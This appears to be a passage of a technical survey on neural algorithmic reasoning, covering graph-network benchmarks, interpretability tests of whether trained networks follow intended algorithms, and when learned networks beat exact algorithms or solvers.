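The answers should also be compared with those of a simple program given only the distances. Always guessing the most common value would be another useful baseline for eccentricity, because most random graphs of the same size share a few eccentricity values.

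### Results since 2023

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova later reported the strongest results on SALSA-CLRS, with perfect scores on its six tasks. Their network used discrete states instead of a broadcast schedule. It also had hints and built-in arithmetic, so this is not an equal comparison with the Flood and Echo Net. Still, the results show that a network can be exact on 1,600 nodes without sending messages in a wave, if it removes small errors after every step.

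Some later work tests on smaller graphs. *MINAR* (2026), which studies the internal workings of trained networks, uses four of the tasks and tests generalisation on random graphs of 80 nodes. The 2023 baselines already labelled more than 99% of nodes correctly on breadth-first search at that size.

Newer benchmarks cover a wider range of problems. *GraphBench* (2025) contains 38 data sets from areas including chip design, weather forecasting and algorithmic reasoning, some with test problems of a different size from those in training. Stoll, Qian and colleagues tested recent message-passing networks and graph transformers, which use attention to exchange information between nodes, and still name generalisation beyond the training distribution as a key challenge. They also tested networks that ignore the edges, a useful control that shows whether a task needs the graph.

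*Can You Hear Me Now?* (Miglior, Tolloso and colleagues, 2025) introduced ECHO ("Evaluating Communication over long HOps"), a long-distance benchmark unrelated to the echo algorithm. Its 10,080 artificial graphs include lines, ladders, grids and trees with diameters from 17 to 40. The tasks on these graphs are to predict distances from a marked source, the eccentricity of every node, and the diameter. Two further tasks are to predict the charge on each atom in a molecule and the molecule's total energy. The artificial training and test graphs have the same mix of shapes and diameters, so ECHO tests whether information can travel far, but not whether a network can handle larger graphs than it trained on.

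Miglior and colleagues found clear performance gaps between popular designs even when the training and test graphs were the same size. *NearFormer* (November 2026), a design in which each node attends to a small selection of other nodes, ranked first on eccentricity in its own paper's comparison. It was competitive on distances from a source, but several older designs did better on the diameter.

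ECHO's long graphs seem suited to testing the Flood and Echo Net, and its molecular tasks would be more informative than its three artificial ones. Breadth-first search from every node would solve all three artificial tasks without any learning, but the number of hops between atoms does not by itself determine their charges.

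## Checking whether the network runs the intended algorithm

A good score on larger graphs shows that the final answers are right, but not how the network computed them. The intermediate states may also be right, meaning that after each round of Bellman-Ford every node holds the distance the algorithm would give it. The network may also compute each round as the algorithm does, by adding the edge length to each neighbour's distance and keeping the smallest sum.

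Mahdavi, Swersky and colleagues (2022) note in *Towards Better Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Tasks* that breadth-first and depth-first search return the same answer on any tree, because each node has only one path back to the source. A network that had learned the wrong algorithm, depth-first search, would therefore score 100% on a breadth-first search test made up of trees. Adding one edge is enough to make the answers differ. In a triangle with source $s$ and nodes $a$ and $b$, breadth-first search reaches both nodes from $s$, but depth-first search goes from $s$ to $a$ and then to $b$, so the predecessor of $b$ is $a$.

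### A network that sorted without insertion sort

A sorting score cannot distinguish one correct sorting algorithm from another. In *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, Mylonas and Spyropoulos trained the official CLRS baseline on insertion sort. To examine its vectors during the run, they applied the output decoder after every step, rather than only after the last step as is usual, on 64 lists of 16 items.

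The decoder returned a fully sorted list in 13 cases after three steps, 32 cases after four and 52 cases after ten. Insertion sort finished none of these lists before step 14. The network's accuracy on a representative hint stayed low. Its vectors contained the sorted list long before insertion sort would have produced it, but the hint decoder could not read the algorithm's current state from them.

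Mylonas and Spyropoulos call this behaviour "rush-to-output" and interpret it as a shortcut, though they acknowledge that they cannot tell from it which other procedure the network uses. The baseline connects every item to every other, so each item could find and point to the largest item smaller than itself in a single round. Those pointers give the sorted order, so an early answer is not suspicious in itself. Their plots of training error also cover only 1,000 steps, while Veličković and colleagues trained the original CLRS baselines for 10,000, so the network might have learned the hints later.

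In the earlier insertion-sort test by Rodionov and Prokhorenkova, the network trained with hints changed its pointers gradually, but it connected them poorly to its final output, as if the hints were a separate task.

The discrete redesign leaves the network much less room to run a procedure other than the intended one. Each item exchanges messages only with its two neighbours in the list. It holds a number and one of six states that mark its role, such as the item being inserted or the item to its left. To insert 3 into the sorted part of 2, 4, 6, 3, 7, the network should swap it with 6 and then with 4, and stop after comparing it with 2. The designers supply the result of each comparison, so the network only has to learn when to swap and how the roles move along the list.

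A distant item cannot detect from its neighbours that an insertion has ended, so an extra node collects information from all the edges and sends a summary to every item. This node needs the extra training target mentioned earlier. The network sorted every test list of up to 128 items with that target and none without it.

The successful network also got every item's state right at every length tested while running on its own predictions, so its intermediate states were correct, unlike the baseline's. This doesn't prove that it will work on longer lists. The extra node weights the edges with a softmax, which can give the one edge that matters less weight as the number of edges grows.

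Following the algorithm this closely also takes many steps. Sorting a random list of 128 items takes about 4,000 sequential swaps, whereas the benchmark's shortened version of insertion sort takes 127 steps.

### How MINAR finds the connections that matter

Correct intermediate states do not show how the network gets from one to the next. *MINAR*, by He, Jenne and colleagues, looks for a circuit, a small set of connections between neurons that produces the network's behaviour. The method comes from research on language models.

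The direct approach is to remove one connection at a time and measure how much the output changes. With 18,240 connections, that takes 18,240 runs for every input. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward runs and one backward pass. One run uses the normal graph. The other uses a corrupted copy with the same nodes and edges, but with all edge lengths set to zero and the starting values of the source and the other nodes swapped. The score of the connection from neuron $i$ to neuron $j$ is

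$$(z_i' - z_i)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \psi_j}$$

Here $z_i$ and $z_i'$ are the values of neuron $i$ in the normal and corrupted runs, $\psi_j$ is neuron $j$, and $L$ measures the difference between the two outputs. If a neuron's value changes from 3 to 5 and the gradient is 0.2, the estimated effect is 0.4. A more accurate version averages the gradient over a series of inputs between the normal and corrupted ones.

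A GNN uses the same neurons at every node of the input graph, so each connection has many scores. He and colleagues average these scores over nodes and graphs, then take the absolute value. Positive and negative effects can cancel in this average, so a connection with a low score may still be important. To build the circuit, they take the highest-scoring connection, add the highest-scoring complete path from input to output that contains it, and repeat with the next connection.

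### The circuits for Bellman-Ford and reachability

He and colleagues applied this to a two-round, minimum-aggregating network trained on two steps of Bellman-Ford. They also trained a similar network to predict both distances and the nodes reachable from the source in two steps of breadth-first search. They tested each circuit by running it alone and by running the network without it.

| Measure | Circuit size | Full network | Circuit alone | Circuit removed |
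| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bellman-Ford only: relative error | 10 of 18,240 connections | 0.058 | 0.055 | 21,871 |
| Joint training: relative error of distances | 11 of 18,432 connections | 0.052 | 0.050 | 58,038 |
| Joint training: reachability accuracy | the same 11 connections | 100% | 98.3% | 82.0% |

Ten is also the minimum number of parameters that Nerem and colleagues derived for two steps. This is strong evidence that the first network runs the intended algorithm. The errors with only the circuit and with the circuit removed show that it is both sufficient and necessary.

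The jointly trained network did not learn a separate breadth-first search. Its circuit is almost identical to the one for Bellman-Ford, and it computes reachability as

$$-0.2927\,h + 2.6463$$

where $h$ is the neuron that represents the distance. The result is positive, meaning "reachable", if $h$ is below about 9. Nodes that the search has not reached start at 1,000, so the rule works as long as real distances are short. Real breadth-first search ignores edge lengths altogether. The test graphs had up to 200 nodes, but they did not expose the shortcut. The circuit alone falls short of the full network by 1.7 points, so other connections must also affect the answer for some nodes.

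### Circuits shared by seven tasks

He and colleagues also trained one network on seven graph tasks, including depth-first search, Dijkstra's algorithm and finding bridges, the edges whose removal disconnects part of the graph. They measured the share of nodes whose output changes when they remove a circuit, which should be high, and the share whose output changes when they keep only the circuit, which should be low. The printed formulas give the opposite shares, but a figure caption confirms this reading. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the first share and one minus the second. For example, shares of 80% and 10% give a score of about 0.85.

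The circuits for Dijkstra's, Prim's and Bellman-Ford's algorithms overlapped considerably, as did those for depth-first search, bridges and articulation points. He and colleagues suggest that this reuse could explain why training on related tasks together helps.

The overlap is weaker evidence about algorithms than the ten-connection circuit. The standard methods for bridges and articulation points use depth-first search, but this network got only 36% of depth-first search predictions right on 80-node graphs, so it can hardly be running that algorithm for any of the three tasks. The corrupted inputs may also have produced some of the overlap. The researchers removed the node positions for all three tasks, and also removed the source mark for depth-first search, so the circuits may share connections that respond to positions. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites earlier work showing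 that high overlap between two circuits does not make them faithful to the network's behaviour.

### How the circuit shrank during training

The Bellman-Ford network did well on larger graphs after about 1,000 passes through the training data, but its circuit still had 73 connections. The penalty on parameter size reduced this to 31 connections after 2,000 passes and ten after 3,000, while the test error stayed almost the same.

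Until about pass 3,000, the final ten connections did not generalise on their own. The network still needed the surplus connections, so they were not leftovers of a memorised solution. Anyone who wants a circuit small enough to read should therefore keep training after the test score stops improving.

In another experiment, the nodes did not count as their own neighbours, so the network had to learn to compare a node's old distance with the best new one. The circuit had 17 connections and approximated the minimum as

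$$\min(a, b) = a - \text{ReLU}(a - b)$$

With $a = 5$ and $b = 3$, this gives $5 - 2 = 3$, and with the values swapped, it gives $3 - 0 = 3$. The connections for this step did not reach their final form until about pass 18,000.

### Five tests and their limits

Someone who has trained a network to follow an algorithm can combine these methods into a procedure.

| Test | What it can rule out | What it cannot rule out |
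| --- | --- | --- |
| Compare predicted hints with the true ones at every step | Procedures that pass through other states | Another way of computing the same states |
| Change the input so that the algorithm and a suspected shortcut disagree | That shortcut | Shortcuts nobody has thought of |
| Vary the family of graphs as well as the size | Rules that work only on the training family | Failures on untested families |
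| Remove the circuit, then run it alone | A circuit that is irrelevant or incomplete on the test inputs | Other circuits, or other readings of this one |
| Repeat with new random seeds | A result that depends on one lucky run | A flaw that all the runs share |

The hint comparison should test each step twice, first from the correct state and then from the state that the model's own earlier steps produced, as *Closed-Loop Graph Algorithm Execution with Small Language Models* (2026) does. The first test checks the learned rule, and the second checks whether errors build up. If each step is right 99.9% of the time and errors are independent, fewer than 2% of 4,000-step runs are free of errors.

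In *Mind The Gap*, Saldyt and Kambhampati (2025) set the weights of a graph attention network by hand so that it ran breadth-first search or Bellman-Ford exactly. They then compared trained networks with these versions on how well they predicted the hints and which neighbours they attended to. The trained networks resembled the algorithm only in the early steps, and neither measure was strongly related to accuracy. Networks trained without hints scored 98.7% on breadth-first search. To score that high, a network has probably kept track of which nodes it has reached, so a mismatch in the hints may mean that the decoder is failing to read information the network holds.

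One way to test for the reachability shortcut is to multiply all edge lengths by increasingly large factors. Breadth-first search would still give the same answers, but the shortcut should start to label reachable nodes as unreachable.

Mahdavi and colleagues tested a network that scored above 98% on finding bridges. Most bridges in the benchmark lie on chains that branch off a well-connected core. For the test, they created 1,000 pairs of graphs. Each graph had two random clusters joined by an edge, and in one graph of each pair, a second edge joined the clusters, so the first was not a bridge. The network classified the first edge correctly in both graphs in only seven pairs, compared with about 250 expected from random guessing. A network that always gave the same answer for both graphs would get no pairs right, so the second edge seems to have made almost no difference to the tested network's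 predictions.

Testing each family of graphs separately shows what causes a failure. Mahdavi and colleagues used graphs in which all nodes have the same number of neighbours, and doubled either the number of nodes or the number of neighbours between training and testing.

| Algorithm | Graph accuracy with twice the nodes | Graph accuracy with twice the neighbours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Depth-first search | 3.7% | 81.6% |
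| Prim's algorithm | 53.2% | 4.5% |

A test that varied only one of these would have made one of the two networks look much better than it was. Stoll and colleagues' algorithmic tasks increase the graph size from 16 to 128 nodes and also change how the graphs are generated, at three levels of difficulty. The number of test graphs also matters. CLRS-30 uses 32 for most algorithms, and a network that fails on 5% of graphs has a 19% chance of passing all 32.

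The removal test also needs a comparison, such as the one in *MechRL* (2026), which substitutes a random set of connections of the same size. The random set should fail if the particular connections matter. The result can also depend on what replaces the removed parts. In language models, *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that a common faithfulness score was higher for the worse of two equally large circuits in 13% to 24% of pairs. On one task with deliberately altered circuits, the rate rose from 4% to 53% when zeros, rather than values from other inputs, replaced the missing signals. Running a GNN circuit alone amounts to using zeros, so repeating the test with other values is worthwhile.

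Even a perfect removal test does not identify a single algorithm. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) searched a tiny network that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that each reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit. The ten-connection Bellman-Ford circuit allows far fewer alternatives because the penalty has removed almost everything else.

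*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a more demanding check, causal scrubbing, which replaces values inside the network with values from other inputs that should be equivalent if the explanation is right. For Bellman-Ford, a builder could replace the vector of a node at distance 3 with that of a node at distance 3 in another graph, and the outputs should not change. A related test inserts the vector of a node at distance 1 instead, which should shorten every route through the original node by 2. However, Méloux and colleagues found that two different algorithms could pass tests of this second kind in the same XOR network.

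Repeating the training with new seeds shows how much a finding depends on one run. He and colleagues retrained each of their two shortest-path networks with four more seeds and found circuits that used different neurons but did the same thing. The reachability shortcut also appeared every time, so it results from the training setup rather than chance.

### Whether the textbook steps matter

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova object that hints can force a parallel network to work sequentially, and they point out that a network not required to follow the textbook steps might find a new method. If a network can sort a list correctly in four steps, there is little reason to make it take fifteen. Méloux and colleagues also discuss a pragmatic view, in which an explanation need not be unique as long as it helps to predict or control the network's behaviour.

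However, tests cover only a finite sample of inputs. Insertion sort has been proven correct for every list, and that proof also covers any network shown to carry out exactly the same steps. The reachability network was right on every test graph, yet its formula implies that it will fail when edges are long enough. The risk of such a failure grows when someone attaches the processor to a new encoder and raw data, because its inputs may then differ from anything in the tests.

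The network's procedure has to be known and correct, but it does not have to be the textbook one. A network in which each item finds the largest item smaller than itself would be as trustworthy as one that runs insertion sort, if its builder could show that it works this way. Nobody has identified the procedure that the CLRS baseline uses, so its scores support claims only about lists similar to those in the tests.

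## Deciding when to use a learned network instead of the algorithm itself

For finding shortest paths in a clean graph with known edge lengths, there is little reason to use a learned network instead of Dijkstra's algorithm, which is exact, fast and already written. A learned network may be worth using when the inputs are raw or incomplete, when the problem has no efficient exact algorithm, or when the computation has to be part of a system that is trained as a whole.

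### Raw or incomplete inputs

A shortest-path algorithm needs one number per edge. A real road has a length, a speed limit, roadworks and weather, which someone must first combine into a single number. The algorithm then finds an optimal path for those numbers, but it may not be the best route on the actual roads.

*Algorithm-Informed Graph Neural Networks for Leakage Detection and Localization* (Zhang and Fink, 2024) applies this argument to water networks, where most junctions have no pressure sensor. The test case, L-Town, has 785 junctions but pressure sensors at only 33. One GNN estimates the current pressure at every junction from the current readings. Another predicts from earlier readings what the pressures would be without a leak. A lasting difference between the two sets of pressures suggests a leak.

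A processor was first trained on the steps of the Ford-Fulkerson algorithm, which finds the largest flow that a network can carry between two nodes, using 1,000 random graphs of 16 nodes. The processor was then frozen, and new encoders and decoders were trained on simulated water pressures. The baseline, ChebNet, is a GNN without any algorithmic training. A combined version gives ChebNet the pretrained network's vectors as additional inputs.

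| | ChebNet | Pretrained network | Combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Error in current pressures | 0.46% | 0.41% | 0.36% |
| The same after moving the sensors | 17.1% | 9.3% | 2.3% |
| Leaks found, out of 23 | 15 | 22 | 17 |

The figure of 22 leaks is misleading, because the pretrained network needed a very low alarm threshold and raised many false alarms. Zhang and Fink don't report how many false alarms any of the models raised. The result with moved sensors is much stronger, but it doesn't show that knowledge of maximum flows caused the improvement. Water pressure depends on hydraulics, not on the largest possible flow, and the combined model also has more parts than ChebNet. A frozen processor with random weights, or one pretrained on sorting, would be a useful control.

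### A primal-dual algorithm as message passing

Exact methods for NP-hard problems can take exponential time, so people usually use an approximation algorithm or a solver with a time limit instead. *Primal-Dual Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (He and Vitercik, 2025) trains a GNN to imitate an approximation algorithm and then to improve on it.

One of the problems is minimum-weight vertex cover. Every node has a weight, and the task is to find the set of nodes with the smallest total weight that contains at least one end of every edge. The algorithm keeps a value for each edge. The values on a node's edges may not add up to more than the node's weight, and the algorithm adds the node to the cover when the sum reaches that weight. In linear programming terms, the node choices are the primal variables and the edge values are the dual variables.

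The payments also guarantee that the algorithm's cover costs at most twice the optimum. Any cover contains an end of every edge, and no node receives more than its price, so the payments total at most the cost of the cheapest cover. Each payment counts towards at most two nodes, so the algorithm's cover costs at most twice that total.

Let $r_v$ be the unpaid part of node $v$'s price and $d_v$ the number of its edges that are still uncovered. Each round computes an increase $\delta_e$ for every uncovered edge and then updates the nodes:

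$$\delta_e = \min_{v \in e} \frac{r_v}{d_v}, \qquad r_v \leftarrow r_v - \sum_{e \ni v} \delta_e$$

In a row $a$–$b$–$c$ with prices 2, 3 and 4, the ratios are 2, 1.5 and 4, so the payments on both edges rise by 1.5. They add up to $b$'s price of 3, so $b$ joins the cover, and it alone covers both edges. The total payment equals the cost of the cover, which proves that the cover is optimal. The algorithm does worse on a single edge between two nodes of price 1. The payment reaches both prices at once, so both nodes join at a total cost of 2, although one node would be enough at a cost of 1.

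He and Vitercik turn this into message passing by giving every edge a node of its own, connected to its two ends. Messages go from the original nodes to the edge nodes, which take a minimum, and then back to the original nodes, which take a sum. Because a network layer only multiplies and adds, their proof handles the division by feeding in logarithms. A linear layer subtracts them, and an exponential activation function turns the difference back into a ratio. With suitable weights, an eight-layer network reproduces every intermediate value of the algorithm, though training may not find those weights.

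The same design works for two other NP-hard problems. Set cover asks for the collection of sets with the lowest total weight that together contain every item, and hitting set asks for the collection of items with the lowest total weight that includes at least one from every set. For hitting set, He and Vitercik used a version of the algorithm that raises all dual variables at the same rate, which requires an extra node connected to all the constraints.

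### How much the network improved on its teacher

The training set had 1,000 graphs of 16 nodes for each problem. The labels were the algorithm's steps and the optimal solutions, which a solver can find quickly at this size. The table gives the cost of the network's solution divided by the cost of the algorithm's solution, so a value below 1 means the network's solution is better.

| Training labels | Vertex cover, 16 / 1,024 nodes | Set cover, 16 / 1,024 | Hitting set, 16 / 1,024 |
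| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steps and optimal solutions | 0.943 / 0.957 | 0.979 / 0.913 | 0.989 / 1.027 |
| Steps only | 0.995 / 0.994 | 1.008 / 0.975 | 1.002 / 1.053 |
| Optimal solutions only | 1.142 / 1.095 | 1.028 / 1.006 | 1.047 / 1.256 |

At 1,024 nodes, the total weight of the network's solutions was 4.3% lower than the algorithm's for vertex cover and 8.7% lower for set cover, but 2.7% higher for hitting set. GIN, a non-aligned baseline trained on optimal vertex covers, produced covers with a total weight 1.3% lower than the algorithm's at 16 nodes but 11.6% higher at 1,024. The aligned network's advantage on vertex cover also depends on the kind of graph, and was less than 1% on 1,024-node star-like graphs and one kind of random graph.

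These are averages, and He and Vitercik acknowledge that the trained network may not keep the algorithm's worst-case guarantee. A user can restore the guarantee by running both the network and the algorithm and keeping the valid cover with the lower total weight.

The approximation algorithm is also fairly easy to beat. On RB200, a set of hard benchmark graphs, the network's covers were 2.9% above the optimum and the algorithm's were 5.8% above, but Gurobi, a commercial solver, came within 1.1% when stopped after one second. On the larger RB500 graphs, the network's covers were 2.0% above the optimum and Gurobi's were 1.9% above.

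The network may be more useful as an aid to the solver. Starting Gurobi from the network's cover reduced the average time to an optimal solution on 500-node graphs from 79.0 to 72.6 seconds. Starting from the algorithm's cover reduced it to 76.7 seconds. The final answer is still exact because the solver completes its own search. At 750 nodes, the network's cover reduced the time only from 299.0 to 292.9 seconds, a difference well within the variation between runs.

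According to *Tackling GNARLy Problems*, solvers discovered by reinforcement learning still mostly lag behind traditional ones, but the case for learning is stronger where no powerful solver exists, for example in designing robust networks.

### Configuring computer networks

An approximate answer is more useful if it is easy to check. *Learning to Configure Computer Networks with Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (Beurer-Kellner, Vechev and colleagues, 2022) studies how to choose router settings that send traffic along the paths an operator wants. Computing the paths from the settings is easy and resembles Bellman-Ford, but the reverse problem is NP-hard, even if the only settings are link weights.

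They created 10,240 training examples by choosing random settings, simulating the routing and recording some properties of the resulting paths as requirements. The GNN then learned the harder reverse task of recovering the settings from the requirements. It had no hints, since it isn't clear what the intermediate steps of that task would be.

The exact alternative, NetComplete, uses a constraint solver. With 16 path requirements, it exceeded a 25-minute limit on seven of eight small networks and on all 16 larger ones, which had up to 153 routers. The GNN averaged 2.9 seconds on the small networks and 88 seconds on the largest group. It met an average of 92% to 95% of the requirements, but met all of them on only five of the 24 networks.

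Random settings, the baseline without any learning, did surprisingly well. In a test with a wider mix of requirements, they satisfied 80% to 87% of the requirements, compared with 93% to 96% for the GNN. The GNN therefore left roughly 60% to 80% fewer violations than random settings.

An operator can simulate each proposal and see which requirements it violates, so a partly correct answer is a usable starting point. The GNN also helps when no settings can meet all the requirements. An exact tool typically returns an error in that case, while the GNN met 90% of them on average in a test with one routing protocol.

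### A step inside a trainable system

Suppose one network predicts travel times and Dijkstra's algorithm uses them to choose a route. A small change in a predicted time usually leaves the route the same, so the gradient is zero and training on the chosen route cannot improve the predictions. Replacing the algorithm with a GNN lets gradients reach the first network. *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* describes this kind of integration into larger trainable systems as the field's goal. A designer could also keep the algorithm and replace its minimum operation with a smooth approximation, in which case the routing step would need no training.

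He and Vitercik tested whether a trained processor could be reused on airport networks. They froze a processor trained on vertex cover, trained a new encoder and used the resulting vectors to help a standard GNN predict how busy each airport is. Accuracy rose from 58.9% to 81.1% in Brazil and from 77.5% to 82.8% in the United States. With vectors from Node2Vec, a general method for describing nodes, it rose to 73.3% and 79.5%. The Brazilian test sets contain only about 26 airports, so the advantage over Node2Vec there is about two airports. The advantage in the United States is smaller in percentage points but equals about eight airports.

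### Language models that reason or write code

A language model can now write a program on request, so the objection that the algorithm is already written applies to more problems. *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?* (Tong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 40 algorithmic tasks, including some from CLRS-30. The models attempted each problem by reasoning in text, by writing code and working out its result themselves, or by writing code that a computer ran.

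| | Reasoning in text | Code traced by the model | Code run by a computer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All tasks, six models | 17.2% | 17.4% | 48.8% |
| NP-hard tasks, six models | 17.6% | 16.8% | 69.7% |
| Subset of tasks, GPT-5.4 | 42.6% | 41.4% | 54.0% |

Writing code hardly helped unless a computer ran it. The 48.8% probably understates how well running the code works, because all three methods scored exactly zero on a group of tasks that includes sorting. Sorting a list takes one line of Python, so a mismatch in the expected answer format seems more likely than a failure to sort. The gap was smaller for GPT-5.4 than for the six main models, and even newer models may do better at both.

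The scores are not directly comparable with those of GNNs on CLRS-30, because Tong and colleagues count only complete answers.

Language models can also make mistakes when translating a problem into code. *Can LLMs Reason Structurally?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on data structures with 5 to 30 elements or operations. Without tools, GPT-5 scored 0.79 overall and 0.46 on the hardest tasks. In a separate test, running code raised the average score of each of the six models, in one case from 0.40 to 0.95. But the programs did badly on graphs described in everyday language, where the models missed connections phrased in unexpected ways.

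If the input is already a graph, a language model only has to write the program once. People can then test the program and run it on graphs of any size without the model. A learned GNN has an advantage only if nobody can specify the program or the program is too slow. *Neural Algorithmic Reasoners informed Large Language Model for Multi-Agent Path Finding* (2025) combines a GNN with a language model to plan routes for several agents at once.

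### Choosing by input and size

| Input and problem | Sensible choice |
| --- | --- |
| Clean graph of any size, efficient exact algorithm | The algorithm |
| Small problem described in words | A language model that writes code, with a check of how it read the description |
| NP-hard problem with a few hundred nodes and at least a second to spare | A solver with a time limit |
| NP-hard problem with about a thousand nodes, many cases to solve quickly | The approximation algorithm and a learned network, keeping the better valid answer |
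| Network of up to about 150 routers, exact tool too slow | A learned network, with a simulator to check its proposals |
| Partial or raw measurements, with training data | A learned network, possibly with a pretrained processor |

The sizes are the ones researchers have tested, not firm limits. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' model needs more than 12 gigabytes of graphics memory for networks of 150 or more routers, and its fixed number of rounds would limit it on much larger ones.

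### Comparisons that a fair claim needs

A network that takes raw data should be compared with the exact algorithm run on estimated inputs. For route planning, an ordinary model could predict travel times from the same traffic data, and Dijkstra's algorithm could then find the route. If the results are equally good, the learned processor is unnecessary. For L-Town, the equivalent baseline would be a calibrated hydraulic simulation. Zhang and Fink say that a well-calibrated simulation would be ideal but is hard to build and maintain, and they compare their networks only with ChebNet.

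The non-aligned network should have the same number of parameters, training data and labels as the aligned one. In the vertex cover experiment, GIN learned only from optimal solutions, while the aligned network also learned from the algorithm's steps. On graphs with 1,024 nodes, a standard message-passing network trained to imitate the algorithm produced covers only 1.8% heavier than the algorithm's, while GIN's were 11.6% heavier. Much of GIN's disadvantage may therefore come from its labels rather than its structure.

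A comparison of total time should include training, preparing the data and checking the answers, with all methods run on comparable hardware. For example, starting Gurobi from the network's cover saves about 6.4 seconds per 500-node graph. If preparing the data and training the network took an hour, the network would start to save time overall after about 570 graphs.
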